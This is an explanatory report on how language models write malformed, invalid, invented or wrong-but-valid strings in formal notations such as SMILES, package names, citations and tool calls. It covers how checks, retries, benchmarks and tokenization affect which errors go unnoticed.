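# Invalid and invented identifiers in formal notations written by language models

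## What makes an error in a formal notation silent

A formal notation is a system of writing with rules strict enough that a program can read it. Chemists use notations that describe a molecule in a single line of text. Programmers install software by typing a package's exact name, and scholars point to papers by reference number. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, now write in all of these notations, and other programs act on the results, often before any person has looked at them. The models sometimes leave a bracket open, name a package that nobody published, or write a correctly formed request for the wrong thing.

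How much harm an error does depends heavily on whether anyone notices it in time. A wrong string is a loud error if some check reports it, and a silent error if it passes every check between the model and the use of its result. An unclosed bracket is usually loud, because it stops the program that reads it, and the model or a person tries again. *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a silent error with a small model that turns a customer's typed order into a ticket for a pizza kitchen. For one order, the ticket is neat and readable but leaves out the customer's coke. Nothing crashes, and the kitchen has no reason to query the ticket.

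### How a model comes to write a wrong string

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that are often several characters long. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole string is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

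P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The probabilities in this loop come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to text like its training data. No step in the loop looks anything up. Some systems always take the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. This removes chance but adds no knowledge, so the most likely continuation can still be false.

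When text follows a pattern, the likely continuation is usually correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts parentheses, which follow consistent rules, with a pet's birthday, which follows none. As models grow, they stop making mistakes with parentheses but still make mistakes about birthdays. Strings in formal notations tend to combine patterns with arbitrary facts. A model that has seen thousands of reference numbers has learned their layout thoroughly, but the digits that belong to a particular paper are arbitrary. If the model saw those digits once or never, it will still write digits, because the layout requires them.

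Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this intuition into a bound. Divide all plausible strings into a set V of correct ones and a set E of wrong ones, and set a quiz. Half the items come from the training text, which the argument supposes to be free of errors, and half are wrong strings picked at random. Let the model take the quiz by counting a string as correct whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong strings. If the model misjudges a share m of the items, then the share of wrong strings among those it writes is at least

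2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and how often those strings actually occur. It should be small after pretraining, the first stage of training. So a model that cannot tell right strings from wrong ones must also write wrong ones. In a simplified setting, the same reasoning shows that the model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Search tools and later stages of training lower the rate, and a model can also avoid the error by admitting that it does not know.

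A formal notation often has no way to express uncertainty. A line of text for a molecule has no symbol for "unsure", and a required field in a request must contain something. Unless a designer adds a way to decline, the string doesn't show that the model was uncertain.

### Four tests

A string in a formal notation can fail to be well-formed, valid, existing or intended. It is well-formed if it obeys the notation's grammar, so that a parser can read it. A parser is a program that turns a string into the structure it stands for. A well-formed string is valid if it also obeys the notation's further rules, such as the number of bonds an atom may have, which a program called a validator can check. A string is existing if the thing it names is in the registry, library or database it refers to. A registry is a public list of names that people and programs can look up or install from, such as PyPI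 for Python. The string is intended if it names the thing the task called for.

The table gives one failure of each test in each of four notations. The molecules are in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters for atoms, bonds, branches and rings. A tool call is a structured request that a model writes and a program executes. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that the request may contain.

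| Failed test | Molecule | Package name | Citation | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | `CC(C` leaves a bracket open | `requests-` ends in a hyphen | A preprint number without its period | A request without its closing brace |
| Valid | `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C` gives one carbon five bonds | `requirements.txt`, a name PyPI prohibits | A preprint number whose month is 13 | `amount="lots"` where the schema requires a number |
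| Existing | A sound structure missing from the catalogue it is ordered from | A plausible name that nobody has registered | A number in the right format that belongs to no paper | `wipe_disk`, where the agent has only `delete_file` |
| Intended | `CCO` (ethanol) for a task about methanol (`CO`) | `serial` for a program that needs `pyserial` | The number of a real paper on another subject | A payment of the right sum to the wrong person |

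A package name can pass the first test and fail the second. The rule in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization* allows letters, numbers, periods, underscores and hyphens, with a letter or number at each end. The name `requirements.txt` follows this rule, but PyPI refuses it. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, people often type `pip install requirements.txt` when they mean to install the packages listed in a file of that name, and an attacker who owned the name could send them malicious code. Slopsquatting, the registering of names that models tend to invent, exploits models' errors in the same way. PyPI also refuses names that clash with Python's standard modules or look too much like an existing project.

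The order of the tests varies. For a tool call, the existence test comes early, because a tool that does not exist has no schema to check the call against. The checker in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) first looks up the tool's name, then checks for fields that the schema does not declare, required fields that the call leaves out, and values of the wrong type, in that order. Some tests also do not always apply. For example, the existence test does not apply when a chemist asks a model for a new molecule, because the chemist wants one that no database holds.

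The more important difference is the information each test needs. A program can decide whether a string is well-formed or valid from a rulebook alone. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line for program code in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. They liken a syntax error to a grammatical mistake because it breaks the language's constraints. A call to a function that a library lacks instead contradicts facts outside the language, so a checker needs an accurate and current list of what exists to catch it.

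No rulebook or list is enough for the fourth test. Iyer argues that if a call names a real tool and its values satisfy that tool's schema, it looks exactly like a correct call, and only the user's intent could show that it is wrong. Neither the list of tools nor the schema contains that intent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, includes a category of such errors, in which the tool and format are right but the call swaps two people's identities or has the wrong date. Finding such an error requires comparing the call with the user's request.

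### Why silence depends on the checks

The same wrong string can cause a reported error in one system and a silent one in another. Suppose a model adds an `override` field, which is not in the schema, to a call that transfers money. A strict program rejects the call and reports the unknown field. A permissive program executes the call with the invented field unless an earlier check rejects it.

The design of a schema also affects whether an error is silent. A schema can specify a field's permitted values, pattern, format or numerical limits, which a validator can then enforce. But a service's documentation may describe the permitted values only in a sentence meant for human readers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SilentProbe* that no validator can enforce such a rule, so a model that picks a reasonable but unrecognised word sends a request that passes every automated check. Moving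 the list of values into the schema lets a validator catch the error without any change to the model.

An error can also be silent at first and become loud later. The packages `serial` and `pyserial` do different jobs, but programs import both under the name `serial`. If a model writes the wrong one into an installation command, the installer finds a real package and finishes normally. The bug report *Package name conflict with pyserial* describes how the import then works, but vague errors appear once the program uses the package for something it was not built to do. A programmer may lose an afternoon to that delay. If an agent has sent a payment to the wrong person, a later complaint from the intended recipient does not recover the money.

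A designer can also give the model a way to make its own trouble visible. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, the companion paper to the pizza demonstration, train their models to answer anything that is not an order with a short refusal string that cannot parse as one. Every real order in their test then ends in one of four ways, and the shares add up to one:

correct + silent + unparseable + refused = 1

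When a model wrongly refuses a real order, the program that receives the refusal can detect it and repeat the request, so only silent errors reach the kitchen.

### The error left after a check

Suppose a model writes a share w of its strings wrong, and a check catches a share c of the wrong ones. Miranda-Pena and colleagues call c the check's recall. Suppose also that the check raises no false alarms, so it never rejects a correct string. The wrong strings that get through make up w(1 − c) of the original total. The check has removed wc, so 1 − wc remains. The wrong share among the strings that pass is therefore

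w(1 − c) / (1 − wc)

With w = 0.20 and c = 0.5, this is 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. If a model writes 1,000 strings and 200 are wrong, the check catches 100 of those, and 900 strings pass, of which 100 are wrong. Catching half the errors cuts the error rate by slightly less than half, from 20% to 11%, because removing the rejected strings also shrinks the total. To reduce the rate to 1%, the check would have to catch about 96% of the wrong strings.

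False alarms raise the share of wrong strings among those that pass. If the same check also rejected a tenth of the correct strings, perhaps because its list of packages was out of date, 720 correct strings would pass along with the 100 wrong ones, and about 12% of the passing strings would be wrong.

The formula treats c as one number, but a real check usually catches nearly all errors of one kind and none of another. Suppose that of the 200 wrong strings, 100 are malformed and 100 are well-formed but name the wrong thing. A perfect parser catches all the malformed strings and none of the others, so c = 0.5 and every remaining error is silent. Adding a second parser would change nothing. A second check that compared each string with the original request and caught half of the remaining errors would reduce the share of wrong strings to 1 in 17, or about 6%. A further check helps only if it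 catches errors that the existing ones miss.

Retries can turn loud errors into silent ones. Many harnesses, the programs that run a model's tool calls and return the results to it, respond to a rejected call by having the model try again. Suppose that without retries, 10% of requests end in a silent error and another 10% in a loud one. If each new attempt has the same odds as the last and the harness continues until one passes, every request ends in an accepted string, but 11% of those strings are wrong. Most of the loud errors become correct strings, but one in nine becomes a silent error.

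Developers often report a validity rate, the share of a model's outputs that a given parser or validator accepts. The rate is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it doesn't measure whether the outputs are correct. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a grammar, can push the rate close to 100%, but Ahmed and colleagues observe that it cannot make a well-formed output correct. A program that answered every request for a molecule with `CCO`, the SMILES string for ethanol, would have a perfect validity rate but would be wrong whenever the request was for another molecule.

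## Malformed SMILES strings and valid strings for the wrong molecule

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* that most chemistry agents build molecules from SMILES strings. The model writes or retrieves a string, and a chemistry toolkit such as the open-source RDKit turns it into the three-dimensional coordinates that a simulation needs. If the string is for the wrong molecule, the toolkit still builds that molecule, and the simulation runs on it.

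### How to read a SMILES string

`C` stands for a carbon atom, `N` for nitrogen and `O` for oxygen. Two atoms written side by side share a single bond, and `=` marks a double bond. The notation usually leaves out hydrogen. Carbon normally forms four bonds and oxygen two, so software that reads `CCO` adds three hydrogens to the first carbon, two to the second and one to the oxygen, which gives ethanol. `OCC` and `C(O)C` are also ethanol, because a writer may start from any atom.

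Parentheses enclose branches. A branch attaches to the atom on its left, according to the *SMILES* chapter in the manual from Daylight, a company that helped develop the notation. In `CC(C)O`, the second carbon is therefore bonded to both the carbon in parentheses and the oxygen after them.

Because a SMILES string is a line of text, the writer represents each ring by cutting one of its bonds and putting the same digit after the two atoms it joined, as Daylight's *SMILES Tutorial* explains. For example, `C1CCCCC1` is cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons. Lowercase letters mark aromatic atoms, which belong to rings like benzene that share some of their electrons around the whole ring. Benzene is `c1ccccc1`, or `C1=CC=CC=C1` with alternating double bonds written out.

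A longer example is 1,1,6-trimethyltetralin. Tetralin consists of two six-carbon rings that share a side. One is a benzene ring, and the other four carbons have only single bonds. The rest of the name adds three methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens), two on carbon 1 and one on carbon 6:

`CC1=CC2=C(C=C1)C(CCC2)(C)C`

The first `C` is the methyl group on carbon 6. The stretch `C1=CC2=C(C=C1)` represents the benzene ring and closes it with the second `1`, leaving the digit `2` open at one of the two carbons the rings share. The next `C` is carbon 1. Its first branch, `(CCC2)`, adds three more carbons and closes the second ring. The final `(C)C` adds the two methyl groups on carbon 1.

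The ring digits in this string cross because ring 1 closes after ring 2 opens but before ring 2 closes. Parentheses never cross, since the last one opened must close first. Fused rings, which share a side, also make a string harder to read. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for the number of bonds on the shortest path between two atoms. Given SMILES strings, GPT-5 was right for 94.8% of molecules without fused rings and 89.3% with them. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 42.5%.

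### Strings that a toolkit rejects

*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) studied how a model represents broken strings by damaging valid strings in five ways, which produced about 300,000 pairs of valid and damaged strings. The table uses the same five classes of damage.

| Class | Sound string | Broken string | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `CC(=O)CO` | `=CC(=O)CO` | The first bond has no atom on its left |
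| Parentheses | `CC(C)O` | `CC(C))O` | The second closing parenthesis has no partner |
| Rings | `C1CCCCC1` | `C1CCCCC` | Ring 1 opens and never closes |
| Valence | `C(C)(C)(C)C` | `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C` | The first carbon has five bonds |
| Aromaticity | `c1ccccc1` | `c1cccc1` | Five carbons cannot pair up into double bonds |

To check an aromatic ring like those in the last row, a toolkit tries to rewrite it with alternating single and double bonds, a step called kekulization. Each lowercase carbon in these two strings must take part in exactly one double bond, so six carbons can pair off but five leave one over. Furan, `o1cccc1`, also has a five-atom ring, but it passes because the oxygen needs no double bond and the four carbons pair off. Pyrrole has a nitrogen in place of the oxygen, with a hydrogen attached that the string must include, as in `[nH]1cccc1`. Without the hydrogen, as in `n1cccc1`,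 the toolkit treats the nitrogen as needing a double bond too, and kekulization fails because five atoms can't pair off.

Only the first two rows break the grammar of SMILES. Depth-First's *SMILES Formal Grammar Revisited* (2020) lists valence, kekulization and the balancing of ring digits among things a formal grammar cannot check. An unclosed ring falls between malformed and invalid. Each character of `C1CCCCC` is in a permitted place, but a parser cannot build the molecule because the ring bond has only one end.

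What counts as valid also depends on the toolkit. RDKit does its chemical checks in a step called sanitization, which a programmer can turn off. *sanitization and file parsing* (2025), a post on an RDKit developer's blog, shows a case in which RDKit, with sanitization off, calculates valences without checking that they make chemical sense. Bugs can also let invalid strings through. An RDKit user found that the toolkit accepted `O=C(CC1SCCC1)c1coooo1N`, in which one oxygen has three bonds, and then rejected the SMILES it had written for the same molecule. In *SMILES validation question*, greg agreed that RDKit should have rejected the original string, and linked to a bug report. A validity rate is therefore hard to interpret without the toolkit's name and settings.

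A few types of error seem to cause most of the rejections. *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products* (2026) trained small models on molecules from living things and found that about a fifth of the error types accounted for about four fifths of the failures. The main ones were failed kekulization and unclosed rings, parentheses and branches. Such counts can miss errors, since a parser may stop at the first problem. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025), for instance, sorted invalid strings into six classes by RDKit's error message and recorded only the first error in each string.

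*SMolLM* (2026) suggests that ring and valence rules are harder for a model than bracket rules. It examined the strings that a small eight-pass model would produce after each pass. After the first pass, 36.1% of the strings had bracket errors, 45.1% had ring errors and 11.6% had valence errors. After the third, bracket errors were down to 3.1%, but ring and valence errors still affected 22.1% and 23.3%. After the eighth, 98.4% of the strings were valid, and valence errors were the largest remaining class at 1.1%. Reading out strings before the final pass distorts the absolute error rates, but separately trained models of different depths showed the same order of difficulty. This order makes sense because matching parentheses requires tracking how many are open, whereas checking valence requires adding up bonds from neighbours, branches and ring digits that may be far apart in the string.

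### A missing methyl group and a misplaced one

Suppose a chemist asks a model for 1,1,6-trimethyltetralin and the model adds a closing parenthesis:

`CC1=CC2=C(C=C1))C(CCC2)(C)C`

The parser rejects the string, and the model can try again. Now suppose that the model instead leaves out one of the methyl groups on carbon 1:

`CC1=CC2=C(C=C1)C(CCC2)C`

This string is valid SMILES for 1,6-dimethyltetralin, so a parser or validator would not flag it. The error shows up only when the chemical formula is compared with the target's, which is C13H18 (13 carbons and 18 hydrogens), while this molecule's is C12H16.

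A program can calculate the formula from the string. For a molecule made only of carbon and hydrogen, the number of hydrogens is

H = 2C + 2 − 2(R + D)

where C is the number of carbons, R the number of rings and D the number of double bonds, counting three for a benzene ring. The target has 13 carbons, two rings and three double bonds, which gives 26 + 2 − 10 = 18. The chemist can get the expected formula from the name, without using the model's string at all. Tetralin is C10H12, and each methyl group replaces one hydrogen with CH3, a net gain of CH2. Three of them make C13H18.

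The formula does not help with the next string:

`CC1=CC2=C(C=C1)CC(CC2)(C)C`

Here one carbon has moved out of the branch `(CCC2)` to a place before it, which puts the two methyl groups on carbon 2 instead of carbon 1. The molecule is 2,2,6-trimethyltetralin, an isomer of the target, with the same atoms in a different arrangement. It still has 13 carbons, two rings and three double bonds, so its formula is also C13H18.

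A validator and a formula check together catch every possible single-character deletion from the 26-character target string. Deleting any of its six parentheses or four ring digits makes it unreadable. Deleting any one of seven of the 13 `C`s also makes it invalid, because it leaves an empty branch, a bond symbol with no atom after it, or a carbon with five or six bonds. The other nine deletions give valid strings for molecules with the wrong formula. Six of these lose a carbon, and three lose a double bond and so gain two hydrogens.

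Models do not drop characters at random, so these proportions do not predict how often a real model's errors would be caught. They do show that a formula check is good at finding lost atoms and bonds, but it cannot detect moved ones. For example, if the last closing parenthesis moves one place to the right, so that `(C)C` becomes `(CC)`, the two methyl groups on carbon 1 become a single two-carbon chain and the formula stays the same.

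Many wrong molecules share the right formula. Tetralin has eight carbons that carry hydrogen. The four in the benzene ring can each take one methyl group, and the other four can each take up to two. Three methyl groups can therefore be placed in 84 ways, which give 42 different molecules because tetralin's symmetry makes each one appear twice. All 42 pass a formula check, as does every C13H18 molecule that is not a tetralin.

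The SMILES strings for two mirror-image molecules can differ by a single character. `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` is L-alanine, one of the building blocks of proteins, and `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O` is D-alanine, its mirror image, which has the same atoms joined by the same bonds.

Catching an isomer requires comparing the string with the request. If the correct structure is on file, a program can convert both strings to a canonical form, a standard spelling that a toolkit chooses for each molecule, and check whether they match. If the request is a description in words, someone has to turn it into features that a program can test. One such feature of the target, which 2,2,6-trimethyltetralin lacks, is a carbon that holds two methyl groups and is bonded directly to the benzene ring.

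### Counting atoms and deriving formulas

A model could try to do the formula check itself. *MOLECULARIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models handle this kind of task. The benchmark has 5,111 questions based on 849 molecules from PubChem, a public database. Counting questions ask how many of some feature a molecule has, and indexing questions ask which atoms make up that feature. Generation questions ask for a SMILES string that meets stated constraints, such as having exactly 13 sites that can accept a hydrogen bond. RDKit computes the correct answers and checks the generated molecules, so grading does not depend on another model's judgement.

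Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 open-weight models, with three attempts at each question. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, at its high reasoning setting, scored highest, with 47.5% correct overall. On questions asking for a single count, it scored 87.0% for composition, such as the number of carbon atoms, but only 41.7% for the layout of the molecule, such as its rings and branch points.

Deriving a molecule's formula is much harder for models than counting its carbons. Averaged over all the models, counting carbon atoms was among the eight easiest of 30 counting tasks, while counting hydrogens and deriving the formula were among the six hardest. This is probably because SMILES leaves the hydrogens out. The string for trimethyltetralin shows all 13 carbons but none of the 18 hydrogens, so a model has to use the bonds at each carbon to work out how many hydrogens it has, then add them up. Writing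 a molecule with a given formula was also difficult, ranking among the three hardest of 31 generation tasks.

In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026), models counted the atoms of specified elements in SMILES strings with between 80% and 90% accuracy. They did better with InChI, a notation that includes the formula in its text. *Back to Basics* (2026) found that errors in counting atoms and bonds grow with the size of the molecule. RDKit can count both exactly, so a developer has little reason to leave the counting to the model.

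A description usually sets several conditions at once, which lowers accuracy further. GPT-OSS 120B at the high setting correctly answered 61.5% of one-part questions but 21.2% of five-part questions, where every part had to be right. If errors on each part were independent, the five-part score would be lower, at about 9% (0.615^5). Bartmann and colleagues found the same pattern in all the top models and conclude that asking for several features together helps with the individual parts, even though the whole question becomes harder.

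They also looked at 300 chains of reasoning for questions that no model had solved. The models generally managed basic parsing and ring structure, but did worse at keeping track of constraints and recognising functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that determine how a molecule reacts. Some wrongly judged a molecule's handedness directly from `@` or `@@`. These symbols describe the direction in which the neighbouring atoms run in the order that the string lists them, so listing two branches in the opposite order reverses the symbol without changing the molecule.

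### The share of failures that a parser catches

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Text-Guided Molecular Discovery*, list validity and meeting the desired properties as separate challenges. With figures for both, it is possible to work out how many failures are loud. If a model's validity rate is v and its accuracy is a, then a share 1 − a of its answers fail, and a share 1 − v fail in a way that the parser reports. An invalid string is never correct, so the parser catches this fraction of the failures:

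(1 − v) / (1 − a)

The table applies this to Bartmann and colleagues' generation questions. The last column gives the share of accepted strings that are wrong, (v − a) / v.

| Model | Valid | Correct | Failures the parser catches | Wrong among accepted strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (high) | 79.4% | 53.7% | 44% | 32% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 85.8% | 46.7% | 27% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 84.5% | 45.5% | 28% | 46% |
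| SEED-OSS 36B | 37.6% | 20.0% | 78% | 47% |
| TxGemma-27B | 85.6% | 6.2% | 15% | 93% |

For the three most accurate models, RDKit's parser catches between a quarter and a half of the failures. Qwen-3 235B and TxGemma-27B, a chemistry model from Google, have almost the same validity rate, but about half of Qwen's valid strings represent the wrong molecule, as do nearly all of TxGemma's. SEED-OSS has a far lower validity rate than Qwen, but about the same share of its valid strings are correct. The parser rejects most of SEED-OSS's failures, so prompting the model again after each rejection would fix many of them.

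Extra training on chemistry did not reliably help models write valid strings either. Llama-3 MolInst, a version of Meta's Llama-3 8B that had this training, gave a valid string for 1.4% of the generation questions, compared with 65.5% for the original model. Bartmann and colleagues attribute drops like this to overfitting, in which a model adapts so closely to the answer formats of its training tasks that it follows other instructions less well.

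A harness could catch the silent failures in the table by using RDKit to test each string against the constraints before accepting it. This is harder when the request doesn't list such constraints. Raja and colleagues had models write molecules from descriptions in words, which is close to the trimethyltetralin task. GPT-5.4-Mini gave a valid molecule 91.6% of the time, but the average similarity to the target was only 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match.

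*MolDeTox* (May 2026) reports an even wider gap on a task in which models edit a molecule to make it less toxic. About 93% of GPT-5.2's strings were valid, but only about 4% matched the reference answer exactly, so a parser would have caught only about 7% of the misses. Exact match is a harsh standard here, because a different edit might also reduce toxicity.

### Results for the newest models

In a paper dated 3 December 2026, Xu and colleagues tested nine recent models on 300 drawings of molecules. For each drawing, a model had to produce coordinates for every atom rather than a SMILES string, using software tools but no internet access. A separate program then compared the atoms, the bonds, the handedness and the rough geometry around certain central atoms with a reference structure. The models built between 26.3% and 85.0% of the molecules correctly, and only 30 molecules were built correctly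 by all nine. The set is deliberately hard, and two thirds of its molecules contain a metal. Accuracy fell most sharply above about 80 atoms.

A formula check would still have caught the failures in which the structure had the wrong atoms. These made up 9 of 45 failures (20%) for GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model; 29 of 109 (27%) for Claude Opus 5.5; and 78 of 143 (55%) for GPT-6 Sol. The instructions may have caused some of the wrong formulas, because they asked for "all explicit hydrogens" without making clear whether to include the hydrogens that a drawing omits.

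So four in five of GPT-6 Astra's failures either would have passed a formula check or had another cause, such as a missing file. The benchmark could also take each correct formula from a reference structure, but a chemist who has only the drawing must first count its atoms. Having the same model count them is risky, because if it missed a methyl group when building the structure, it may miss it again when counting.

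## How tokenization and the choice of notation affect errors

A program counts the carbons in a SMILES string by reading it one character at a time. A language model reads the string as tokens, each identified only by a number. The number for `CCCC` doesn't show that the token contains four `C`s, so the model has to learn from its training data that the token stands for four carbons.

### How byte-pair encoding builds tokens

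A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers usually build one with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a training text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common strings become single tokens, so texts need fewer tokens and take less computation to process.

Suppose the training text is just the words `School`, `Scheme` and `Science`. The pair `S` and `c` occurs three times, `c` and `h` twice, and every other pair once, so the first merge creates the token `Sc`. The most frequent pair is now `Sc` and `h`, which occurs twice, so the second merge creates `Sch`.

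To split a new text, the tokenizer starts with individual characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For example, the SMILES string for thioanisole, a benzene ring joined to a sulfur atom that also carries a methyl group, is `CSc1ccccc1`. As an illustration, the toy tokenizer above would split this string as follows, though a real tokenizer may split it differently.

`C` · `Sc` · `1` · `c` · `c` · `c` · `c` · `c` · `1`

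The second token, `Sc`, combines the sulfur and the first carbon of the ring, because the two letters often occur together in English words. The ring digit after it belongs only to the carbon. SMILES also writes scandium as `[Sc]`, so the same token can stand for one atom or two.

A tokenizer trained on SMILES strings can still split chemical units. *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products* trained one on about a million molecules, and its early merges included `C(`, `O)` and `[C@`. The first joins a carbon to the parenthesis that opens a branch, and the last is only the start of a bracketed atom. Byte-pair encoding chooses merges by frequency alone, and frequent pairs often cross the boundaries between chemical units.

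Atom-level tokenization gives each atom its own token, so `Cl` (chlorine) and `[C@@H]` stay whole, whereas a character-level tokenizer splits them. One version, Atom-in-SMILES, also includes each atom's surroundings in its token. Ethanol, `CCO`, becomes `[CH3;!R;C]`, `[CH2;!R;CO]` and `[OH;!R;C]`. The first token stands for a carbon with three hydrogens, outside any ring and bonded to another carbon. These tokens show the hydrogens that SMILES leaves out.

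A tokenizer can also destroy information. The tokenizer for ChemBERTa-2, a chemistry model, turns both `[C@H]` and `[C@@H]` into plain `C`. The model therefore receives the same input for L-alanine and D-alanine, and no amount of training could enable it to distinguish them.

### Runs of carbons

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's tokenizers turns a run of 300 `b`s into 75 copies of the token `bbbb`, and a run of 302 into the same 75 tokens followed by one `bb`. A model that needs the length of the run has to know how many letters each token contains, count the tokens and do the arithmetic.

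Carbon chains pose the same problem. The SMILES string for stearic acid, a common fatty acid, begins with 18 `C`s, and the string for palmitic acid, another fatty acid, begins with 16. If a tokenizer split the chains the same way as the `b`s (again an illustration), stearic acid would begin with four `CCCC` tokens and one `CC`, and palmitic acid with only the four `CCCC` tokens. Leaving out the `CC` token would turn stearic acid into palmitic acid. A parser would accept the result, but a formula check would catch the error.

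Shorter tokens seem to make character-level tasks easier. *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark of how well models know the characters in their tokens, repeated its character-level tasks with random strings of consonants in place of words. The random strings averaged 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for the words. Models did as well or better on the random strings in every task except inverse spelling, where a bias towards writing real words may have hurt them. The random strings differed from the words in more than token length, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about tokenization.

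### Comparing tokenizers on the same notation

The natural-products study is a more direct test because it kept the notation fixed and changed the tokenizer. It trained 48 small models from scratch, covering eight tokenizers, three model designs and two ways of dividing the data. Each model wrote 100,000 SMILES strings. The table gives averages over the six models that shared each tokenizer.

The last three columns are estimates of how many of every 100 strings failed for each reason, calculated by multiplying the share of strings that were invalid by each reason's share of the errors in the study. These figures are approximate because RDKit checked validity and a different parser sorted the errors. That parser counts unclosed rings as syntax errors.

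| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Valid | Syntax | Kekulization | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 48 | 80.0% | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Atom-in-SMILES | 1,023 | 81.3% | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Byte-pair, general chemistry | 7,924 (about 1,700 used) | 78.4% | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Byte-pair, natural products | 60 | 79.7% | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Byte-pair, natural products | 100 | 80.8% | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Byte-pair, natural products | 1,000 | 80.2% | 15 | 3 | 2 |
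| Byte-pair, natural products | 7,924 | 68.8% | 26 | 3 | 2 |
| Byte-pair, natural products | 30,000 | 53.8% | 41 | 4 | 2 |

The two largest natural-products vocabularies did clearly worse, and almost all of the extra failures were syntax errors. Kekulization failures became slightly more common, but syntax errors grew much faster. The study reports each error type as a share of the rejected strings, so its figure for kekulization failures fell from 15% with characters to 8% with the largest vocabulary.

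*Chemical Language Models for Natural Products* suggests that the large vocabularies merged symbols that don't belong together. One token in the 7,924-token vocabulary is `[C@@H]3[C@H](`, which contains two atoms, a ring digit and an opening parenthesis. A model that generates this token outputs all of them at once. The study also suggests that a very large vocabulary has many rare tokens, so the model has few examples of each to learn from. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

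With vocabularies of about 1,000 tokens, the validity rates for Atom-in-SMILES and byte-pair encoding differ by only about one percentage point, even though only Atom-in-SMILES tokens follow the boundaries between atoms. Models that shared a tokenizer often differed by more. With the 100-token vocabulary, for example, validity ranged from 76.6% to 85.4%. Tokens that cut across chemical units therefore seem to do little harm by themselves, at least when a model learns SMILES with those tokens from the start. The result may not apply to general-purpose models, which learn most of their tokens from ordinary text.

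The models in this study also generated molecules without a specified target, so the study could not measure how tokenization affects how often they write a valid string for the wrong molecule.

### MolJSON

A developer who cannot change a model's tokenizer can still change the notation. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* introduced MolJSON, which lists a molecule's atoms and bonds in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Ethanol looks like this:

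```
{"atoms": [{"id": "a1", "element": "C"},
           {"id": "a2", "element": "C"},
           {"id": "a3", "element": "O"}],
 "bonds": [{"source": "a1", "target": "a2", "order": 1},
           {"source": "a2", "target": "a3", "order": 1}],
 "charges": null,
 "aromatic_n_h": null}
```

Each atom has a label, and each bond gives the labels of the two atoms it joins. The last two fields record electric charges and the hydrogens on aromatic nitrogens, and software works out the remaining hydrogens. Rings need no matching digits, because the bond that closes a ring is listed like any other. Branches need no parentheses. The order of the entries does not matter.

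The study compared MolJSON with SMILES and IUPAC names, the systematic names that chemists use in publications. GPT-5 worked at low reasoning effort and without tools, on molecules that PubChem added after the model's release. The path task, described in the previous section, used 2,919 molecules. In the constraint task, GPT-5 had to write a molecule with specified ring sizes and specified distances between its fluorine, chlorine and bromine atoms.

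| GPT-5's task | MolJSON | SMILES | IUPAC name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a molecule and count the bonds on a path | 98.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Write a molecule that meets constraints | 95.3% | 64.0% | 76.3% |
| The same, with two fused rings | 91.5% | 41.5% | 56.4% |
| Translate an IUPAC name into the notation | 71.0% | 43.7% | – |

The gap between SMILES and MolJSON is much wider for writing than for reading. GPT-5 translated SMILES strings into MolJSON correctly 92.3% of the time, so it could usually read a SMILES string that someone else had written. But it got more than half of the translations from names into SMILES wrong, which is the trimethyltetralin task from the previous section.

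GPT-5 still got 29% of the names wrong with MolJSON, and a validator would miss any of those answers that were valid.

### Whether the gain comes from notation or tokenization

MolJSON changes both the notation and the tokens. It states the connections explicitly and puts punctuation between atoms, which makes a token like the `Sc` in thioanisole unlikely. The study did not vary the tokenization of any one notation, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

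The errors suggest that the choice of notation matters a great deal. On path questions, GPT-5 scored 98.5% with MolJSON whether or not the molecule had fused rings. With IUPAC names, its accuracy fell from 96.9% without fused rings to 66.2% with them. Fused rings complicate a name and make the ring digits in SMILES cross, but in MolJSON they only add ordinary bonds to the list. Token boundaries alone seem unlikely to explain this difference. GPT-5 also averaged 1,854 tokens per answer with SMILES and 1,021 with MolJSON, which fits the study's explanation that the model first has to reconstruct the molecule's connections from the SMILES string.

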